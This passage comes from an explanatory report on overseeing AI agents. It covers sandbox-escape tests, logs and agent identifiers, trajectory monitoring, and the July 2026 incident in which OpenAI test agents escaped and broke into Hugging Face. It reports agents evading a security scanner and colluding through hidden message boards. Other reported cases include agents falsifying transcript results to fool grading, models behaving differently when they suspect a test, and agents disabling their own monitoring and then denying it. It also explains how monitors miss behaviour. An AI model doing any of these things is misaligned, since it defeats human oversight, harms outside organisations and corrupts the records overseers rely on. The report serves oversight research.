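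Anthropic's staff describe a test of this kind in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which is probably the source of the figures for Mythos 5.2. The agent gets a routine task in a sandbox with a flaw, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models left the sandbox in between a fifth and a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did. If this is the same test, 3.1% is the share of scenarios in which the model misused what it found outside, and it left the sandbox several times as often.

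O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures during use reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These measures included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weak points. If the largest reduction applied to a model that had reached outside in a third of cases, the rate would fall to about 1.3%. Such a large effect from so little explanation would suggest that many of these agents had misjudged where the boundary was and weren't determined to cross it.

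From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, the share of actions that are harmful in this type of situation (h in the earlier formula for harms that get through) fell by a factor of about 12. Developers can therefore change what an agent does without slowing it down, and the gain doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing anything.

The 3.1% rate doesn't measure how misaligned the model is. The scenarios were deliberately tempting, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. But an agent that met 22 such temptations would have about an even chance of misusing something at least once, if each carried the same independent risk. The test also covers only one kind of misconduct. A model that stays within its sandbox could still treat permission for a small chore as permission for a large payment. The results also don't show why the model behaved as it did. It might give real weight to limits that people set,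 or it might have learned to avoid trouble in situations that look like this one.

### When the model suspects a test

A model might also behave well because it thinks it is being watched. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

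If a model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, which was 96% of the time, and otherwise misused things from outside the sandbox as often as Mythos 5 did, its overall misuse rate would be 4% of 39%, or about 1.6%. That is lower than the 3.1% Anthropic measured, so that figure alone can't rule out a model that is no better than its predecessor when it doesn't suspect a test.

There are good reasons not to assume the worst. The two percentages come from different tests. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. It may also suspect tests during real work, in which case its behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its behaviour there. Suspicion can also make a model look worse. Menon and colleagues found signs of suspicion in some of their transcripts and speculated that a model might abandon its assigned goal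 to show the testers how flexible it was.

A model that mistakes real work for a test is dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

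An agent's suspicion that it is being tested weakens some experiments more than others. In *The Memory Trap*, the agent saw the same artificial task with and without its note, so a general suspicion of tests would have affected both conditions and can't easily explain a jump from 0.5% to 80%. A comparison between two models is more vulnerable, because the newer model may be better at recognising the test. More realistic scenarios would help for a while, but models are getting better at recognising those too. The remaining option is to study what agents did on real tasks.

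## Inspecting an agent's whole course of action

To study what an agent did on a real task, people need a record of it. OpenAI's 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, warned that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards will probably make up an explanation. The paper suggested also inspecting the agent's actions, giving each agent an identifier and having a second AI watch it. Two later papers developed these ideas. *Visibility into AI Agents* compared ways to collect information about agents, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added shared systems for certifying agents, reporting incidents and undoing what an agent has done.

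### Logs of actions and memory

An activity log records what an agent receives and what it does. Part of the log for the room in Leeds might look like this:

```
10:41  read memory note 12, written last June: "two regulars use wheelchairs"
10:42  opened the web page of room A (£450)
10:42  wrote memory note 31: "Cheaper room ruled out: stairs. Take the £540 room"
10:44  asked permission to book room B and pay a £100 deposit: organiser agreed
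10:45  submitted the booking form for room B
```

The scaffold records each event as it happens, so the log doesn't depend on what the model reports. The organiser can see which note the agent read before choosing a room and check whether the note is still true. The log can't show how much the note influenced the model, and it is reliable only if the agent can't edit it. Nachkov and colleagues' small agent could write files in its own program's folder, so a log kept there would have been weak evidence.

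A log of actions can also reveal memory that the agent keeps outside its memory file. OpenAI's white paper raised the possibility that an agent might store information on the open internet and retrieve it in a later session. Someone who inspected only the memory file would miss this, but the log would include the upload.

The company that runs an agent can log all its inputs and outputs, while a booking site the agent uses can log only the requests it receives. Some harms appear long after the agent has finished. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that interviews and hires staff. Its bias might become clear only when someone compares hiring across many companies. Logs would then have to outlast the agent, and if the user had replaced it with another agent that had the same memory, an investigator would have to link the two agents' logs.

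Unlike an approval prompt, a log doesn't make the agent wait, and it covers many more actions. But a person who reads it finds a mistake only after it has happened. OpenAI's paper therefore suggests that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

Agents can produce such records automatically, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts as an advantage over people who act on someone else's behalf. Many products make little use of this ability. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten showed users a detailed record of actions and reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without the details. Twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. The index relies on public documents and developers' replies, so some companies may keep fuller internal logs that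 it missed.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

Suppose the venue in Leeds receives 40 bookings from agents in one night and none of the groups turns up. The venue needs to know whether one agent made all the bookings and who is responsible for it, but it can't read the logs on other people's computers. An identifier attached to each request could provide this information. If the agent had started other agents to do some of the booking, their identifiers could link them to the original.

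An agent can be identified without revealing its user to everyone. Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to number plates, which link cars to drivers through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's name and release it only when needed, such as for legal action. OpenAI had suggested keeping identifiers optional in many circumstances but letting businesses demand them when private data or money is involved.

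An identifier could also carry certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it. But certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

Few agents identify themselves reliably. In the index, seven of the 30 had stable, published technical details that let websites recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, which made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against OpenAI's published key to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature alone doesn't show which user the agent is acting for.

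*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) treats tracing an agent to its owner as an unsolved problem and proposes a method that doesn't require every agent to register. An investigator puts a distinctive marker in material the unknown agent will read, and the company that runs the model searches its traffic for the marker. In tests on real agents, simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to avoid being traced, and more elaborate markers survived paraphrasing.

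Identifiers have probably spread slowly because they are useful only if other businesses recognise them, whereas a company benefits from monitoring its agents or being able to undo their actions even if few others do the same, as Chan and colleagues point out. Websites can also block an agent more easily if it identifies itself. For now, the law puts little pressure on companies to adopt identifiers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and many agents may not count as high-risk.

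### Monitoring an agent while it works

Logs and identifiers are most useful after something has gone wrong. A monitor can catch a problem earlier, but it has to decide quickly. *Visibility into AI Agents* therefore described live monitoring as best suited to clear rules, such as a cap on usage or a ban on sending out sensitive data. The paper also suggested combining information from several agents, because some problems, such as price-fixing, don't show up in any one agent's behaviour.

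OpenAI's white paper had already listed several difficulties. If a copy of the agent's model reads everything the agent writes, the computing required may double. A smaller monitor needs less computing but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. Malicious text that hijacks an agent might also hijack the monitor that reads it.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If an agent has invited two of five people to a meeting when its user stops it, those two may turn up to find nobody else there. OpenAI's paper suggested that agents prepare for this, for example with a message that tells the invitees the meeting may not happen. In the index, 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that act autonomously had none documented, and on some business platforms users cannot stop one agent without stopping them all. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore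 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described the infrastructure for agents as less mature at detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI has gone further in monitoring the models its staff use, partly because one of them misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart.

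When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept looking for a way around it. Once, while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it found a significant improvement. It had been told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

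In another case, the model was working on a problem when it found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised the next one. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that the disguise was meant to get past the scanner. Anyone reading that text would have seen the purpose of the disguise, but the scanner only checked individual actions for a forbidden item.

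AISI has seen similar persistence. A mistake in the set-up had made one of its tests impossible to solve, and the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems through an outside service. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also gave users more ways to inspect long sessions and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The user can then review what happened and let the model continue if it was a false alarm. After testing the changes, OpenAI restored limited access.

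### How judging a trajectory differs from judging an action

A check on single actions compares each proposed action with a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. It starts afresh with the next action. A trajectory monitor keeps going through the whole run, roughly as follows:

1. Keep a record of the user's instructions and limits, including anything the user has refused.
2. Add each new action and its result to the record.
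3. Work out what outcome the actions so far are leading to.
4. Compare that outcome with what the user has allowed.
5. If they conflict, pause the session and alert the user.

Suppose the organiser in Leeds refuses to let the agent pay a deposit on the £540 room because a colleague hasn't agreed to the cost. The agent's only rule about money is to get approval for payments.

| What the agent does next | Judged alone | Judged with everything before it |
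|---|---|---|
| Asks the venue whether it takes bookings without a deposit | A harmless question | Possibly useful if the colleague agrees |
| Sends the venue the organiser's billing address | An ordinary detail | Odd, because nobody has agreed to book |
| Accepts terms under which the venue will send a bill for £540 | Not a payment, so it needs no approval | Commits the organiser to a cost they haven't agreed to |

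The check on single actions never raises an alarm, because none of these actions is a payment. A trajectory monitor should pause the agent before it accepts the terms. It should probably ignore the question about deposits, since an agent that stopped for every such question would be useless. The billing address is a harder case, because an alarm there leaves more time to prevent the booking but is based on weaker evidence, so more of the alarms will be false. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

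Reading a whole trajectory also takes much more computing. If a run has 1,000 actions of 500 tokens each, reading each action once takes 500,000 tokens, but rereading the entire record after every action takes about 250 million. Rereading it only after every 50 actions cuts this to about five million, but the agent can do a lot between checks. The monitor could instead read a summary, though the summary might leave out the instruction the agent is breaking.

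Even a monitor that reads everything in a session may miss attacks spread over several sessions, like those Wu and colleagues tested. OpenAI doesn't say whether its monitor takes into account suspicious behavior from earlier sessions.

### What the replays can show

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop. Only a time-out prevented the damage, so the low-severity rating seems generous.

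The report doesn't give detection rates. A rise from 10% to 40% would be considerable, and so would a rise from 60% to 95%, but they would leave very different risks. The report also doesn't give the number of replays. Even if the safeguards caught all of 20 serious attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The replays also don't repeat exactly, because the model's output is partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct each situation perfectly, so good behavior in a replay might have been chance. And because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these kinds of failure, the replays are weak evidence about new kinds.

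We also can't tell which change helped most. If the number of harmful actions that got through fell by nine tenths, the monitor might have caught nine out of ten while the model tried as often as before, or the training might have prevented nine out of ten attempts while the monitor did nothing. The training might also have prevented a little over two thirds of attempts, with the monitor catching the same share of the rest. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the old and retrained models many times on the same tasks, with and without the monitor, and it reports no such comparison. It does say that it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed, but that result reflects all the changes together and covers only circumventions that someone noticed.

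A monitor that catches every attempt still leaves a model that keeps trying. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by Mowshowitz, praised the company for pausing access but argued that the remedy mostly catches attempts without removing the motive. Mowshowitz also doubted that forgetting was the real problem. In one case, a forgotten instruction could explain why the model published a result that it was supposed to post only to Slack. In the other, the model wrote that it was disguising its attempt to get the private solutions so that it could get past the scanner, which forgetting can't explain.

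Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI never explained why its earlier system had caught the incident only afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools, which may partly explain the delay.

OpenAI was also judging its own system. It deserves some credit for disclosing embarrassing failures, but a company that wants to resume using a model has a reason to view its safeguards favourably. AISI gave more information about a monitor it had built to detect cheating. It checked the monitor against examples people had identified by hand, estimated how many the monitor missed, and treated the resulting counts as minimums.

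Outsiders can also assess agents and their monitoring. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with the companies' monitoring. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge. METR didn't test OpenAI's new monitor, but its access shows that such a test would be feasible. OpenAI has at least broadened its own checks. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system.

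### What monitoring costs

In August, after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI described a larger monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-severity alert is false. This process could interrupt a run that lasts for days, but it would be far too slow to stop an accident like the 90-second deletion of computing jobs at Anthropic.

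OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watches, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. That is much less than the doubling the company warned about in 2023. Running the compute-intensive investigators on only some of the activity probably accounts for much of the difference. For example, if the detectors use 2% as much computing as the agent, and the investigators use three times the agent's computing on 6% of its activity, the total is 2% + 18% = 20%.

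A 20% compute cost is still large. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass it on to customers and hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors. Companies that compete on price may be tempted to monitor less, as OpenAI's white paper warned.

### Privacy

If an agent reads someone's email, pays their bills and books their travel, its log records much of that person's life. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that governments or the companies running agents could use such records for surveillance. OpenAI's white paper adds that people may censor themselves if they know someone is monitoring their agent. Chan and colleagues note that leaked logs could also show criminals which agents are worth attacking.

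Live monitoring can avoid some of these problems because a monitor can check an action without storing it. By 2024, some cloud providers offered business customers language models without logs, subject to live checks for abuse. A trajectory monitor, however, needs some record of what the agent has done until the run ends, which may take weeks, and an investigator may need that record months later. To trace an unknown agent by planting a marker, the company must also be able to search what its models have read.

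The main remedy in *Visibility into AI Agents* is to collect more detail for risky work than for harmless work and to give each reader only what they need. In the Leeds example, the organiser could see the whole log, while the venue would see only the agent's identifier and the booking. A regulator counting agents' bookings would need only the total, not the organiser's name or the note about who uses a wheelchair.

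## What the July 2026 Hugging Face incident showed about noticing and stopping

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security tools had raised alarms twice in the preceding weeks, and staff had investigated both. But OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

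Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from a technical report by OpenAI and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with the usual hacking safeguards switched off, to measure everything they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

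Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in an internal service meant for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

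### What staff saw, and when

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What overseers saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet during training and left one another messages | An internal team noticed an agent doing this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the software service | An alert led staff to the test and the message board; they advised that the run need not stop |
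| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After another alert, staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and told its maker about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Got back online and set up a new message board | Staff had approved the restart of the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code | Hugging Face cut off their access; OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
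| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test, and a day later they made the connection with Hugging Face |

On 27 June the staff on call already knew most of the important facts. They had traced the suspicious traffic to the test, and they knew agents were using the software service both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff can easily dismiss an alarm as expected.

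According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance when the service failed a week later. Staff treated the takeover as a fault in the service, fixed the fault and restarted the tests. Within about a day, the agents had found another way onto the internet and another way to exchange messages. The repair had limited what the agents could reach, but it hadn't changed their impossible tasks or their inclination to cheat.

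After an alarm goes off, someone still has to understand what it means, and someone with authority has to hear about it and act. In June the alarm worked, but these later steps failed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

METR found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. One wrote that there was no user to notify. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A channel for reporting problems to a person would be easy to add, and Anthropic included one among the measures that reduced misbehaviour in its sandbox tests. It might not have helped much here, because these agents never looked for a way to report anything.

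### Reading 1,300 transcripts in six days

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 working years for all of them.

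Other agents did most of the reading. The investigators directed copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts and pick out passages for people to check, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to catch some of the errors, and they expect others remain.

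The model also judged the agents too charitably. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the copy of the model that summarised the episode didn't make the deception clear. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about. The model was itself one of the two in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

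This weakens their more reassuring findings in particular. METR reports that agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to excuse deception, it would have under-reported reasoning about hiding from people. The counts of agents and messages depend much less on its judgement.

### Records that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained results agents had falsified. A transcript might show an agent running a harmless command and receiving output the command never produced. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about.

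The agents tried to fool the test's scoring software. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the software would examine their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Early on, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without attacking anything, and METR thinks they could have submitted those codes and received full marks. Much of the later activity, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check they expected.

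The agents never managed to rewrite the stored record of earlier events, as far as METR could tell, but they could sometimes make the record false as it was created. An agent's log can therefore be inaccurate even if nobody has edited it, so an investigator also needs a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the logs of the company it contacted.

METR did some cross-checking of this kind by searching its transcripts for the points where agents wrote 100 randomly chosen messages from the message board. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had small gaps. This is good evidence that few participants were missing, but it can't show whether a transcript is accurate about everything else its agent did.

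The agents' written reasoning was more reliable evidence than the record of their actions. Agents rarely tried to disguise their reasoning, and they often wrote that they meant to cheat or tamper with the record. This supports the argument that agents leave a readable trail. But OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on agents that helped its staff write code, so the trail was of little use until the attack was over.

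### Where OpenAI and METR differ

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and concluded that about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scoring, while roughly 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or records of earlier attempts. These percentages are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol made the classifications and the investigators had no time to check them closely. The difference still matters for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would not remove the agents' other reason for the attack, which was to understand the scoring.

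The two accounts also seem to conflict about whether agents altered records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if OpenAI means only that no agent changed a log after the event. Anyone who read only OpenAI's statement would probably trust the logs too much.

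The accounts agree on most other points, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work and METR depended on OpenAI for its data. OpenAI first gave METR only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out what was missing, received a much fuller set and substantially revised its findings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. METR says that it took no payment and that the removals didn't affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. It also admits that it was mindful of not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

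The largest gap is that METR agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans for improvement. METR asked about the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. No independent investigator has therefore published an assessment of the decision on 27 June, or of the decision to restart the tests ten days later.

METR also couldn't explain why so many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. It suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs unexpectedly. The stoppage, which may have been accidental, slowed the attack more than anything OpenAI's staff are known to have done that week.

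### From a 30-minute deadline to a 35-second halt

OpenAI shut down the research model on 25 July. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In the same statement, it introduced the 30-minute deadline for clearing the most serious alerts.

Under the new rule, a run stops unless staff can show in time that the alarm is false, whereas in June the test continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The 30-minute rule might not have changed the outcome in June, because it applies only to alerts that the monitoring system gives the highest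 priority. The June alert concerned suspicious network traffic inside a hacking test and might not have been rated that high.

The rule applied to a real case on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert, although the rule allows only 30 minutes for a serious alert.

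OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. By November, OpenAI had a central system for stopping research jobs. Its *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between "a decision to intervene" and the moment the model stops producing output.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends Control Room the identity of a job that must stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The software stores permissions briefly to save time, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.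 A fault therefore stops the agents, which can interrupt a lot of research.

### What a faster halt would have changed

The July and September incidents went wrong at different points.

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From the first breach to the alert that led to a stop | 8 days 7 hours | 12 minutes |
| From that alert until staff stopped the agents | 5½ hours | About 2½ hours |
| Most of the total time that a faster halt could have saved | Under 3% | Over 90% |

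For July, the first breach is when Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal information, and the stop is when staff began shutting down the test. For September, the first breach is the agent's first successful question. A 35-second halt would have removed nearly all of the delay in September. In July it would have removed only the last few hours of a delay of more than eight days, and it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents had lost their access six days before the alert.

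OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about cheating, and with that much warning even a halt that took an hour would have been fast enough. But OpenAI developed the expanded monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and it gives no figure for false alarms. If one run in 1,000 set off a false alarm of the highest priority, a batch of 20,000 runs would produce 20 of them, and staff who had cleared those might check a real alarm less carefully.

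Stopping and containment have improved faster than detection since July, or at least OpenAI can demonstrate the improvement more easily. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can time a halt and test a barrier, but they can't easily count the problems that no monitor has flagged. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, counted from when the monitoring system finds something. AISI's December tests suggested that detection is also getting harder.

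Agents can also interfere with detection directly. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their work and weren't trying to escape oversight, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

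Over-persistence could well explain the first part. The agents that Liang and colleagues tested also stretched a narrow permission into a broad one, without any sign of hostility. Over-persistence explains the false denial less well, because denying the change didn't help finish the task, unless the agent expected an honest answer to interrupt its work. The motive matters for judging what the agents might do next, but a weakened monitor is a problem whatever the motive. Control Room stops everything if it fails, but a monitor that has stopped noticing things looks the same as one with nothing to report.

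### Why stopping the model may not stop the harm

Halting a model stops its output but leaves its earlier effects in place. In July the agents left programs running on Hugging Face's computers, created administrator accounts and stored stolen material with another company. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI. Switching off the first model wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI's staff had to delete accounts, rebuild systems and replace passwords and keys.

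Hugging Face could replace its stolen keys, but nobody can make a copied file private again. Gardhouse and colleagues doubted that a rollback was possible in cases like this. The June alert also gives some support to their doubts about choosing an emergency switch's triggers in advance, since the staff saw the event and didn't think it called for a halt.

Even a 35-second delay between the decision to stop an agent and the halt is a long time for some kinds of harm. At the rate of the runaway deletions at Anthropic, the agent would delete another 78 computing jobs in that time.

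Politicians have nevertheless taken up the idea of a kill switch, a way to shut down a dangerous AI system quickly. Stan reports that a bill introduced in the US Congress in July would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down such a system, while a rival Senate bill would leave the switch with the companies. In September, California's governor signed an order telling officials to work towards a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular checks that it works. Those checks may be the most useful part, because OpenAI didn't discover that its automatic stop wasn't working until it needed it.

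Experts quoted in the same article doubt a switch would be enough. Companies run large models in many data centres and may not control all of them. Engineers also design these centres to keep working when one part fails. Control Room avoids much of this difficulty because it covers OpenAI's own research systems, but it couldn't stop a model whose weights somebody else had downloaded or stolen.

### How common is this behaviour?

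OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Each of these had appeared before. The report describes agents leaving one another messages in May, and OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least then.

In September, outside researchers revealed another case. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages on a public German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* criticises the company for keeping quiet about the episode while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since begun work on a framework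 for disclosing such incidents.

Several cases show that the behaviour wasn't unique to one week in July, but they can't establish how often it happens, because a case becomes public only if people notice and disclose it. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board, so they don't show what share of all agents would have joined. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. The 1,200 participants were 6% of the total if it launched 20,000 and 2% if it launched 60,000. They also weren't independent cases. They ran on two models, worked on similar tasks and read one another's messages, so a few agents' discoveries drew in hundreds of others.

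The test conditions also differed greatly from ordinary use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and scaffold from its commercial products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This suggests that customers' agents are much less likely to do so, though even a low rate could produce many cases over millions of runs.

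Estimating how common the behaviour is would require examining a random sample of runs, including uneventful ones, and reporting how many runs it contained. OpenAI has come closest with a retrospective review of millions of runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the share that were serious rose sharply. These trends are better evidence than any single incident that training was making the problem worse, but they describe only one model's training.
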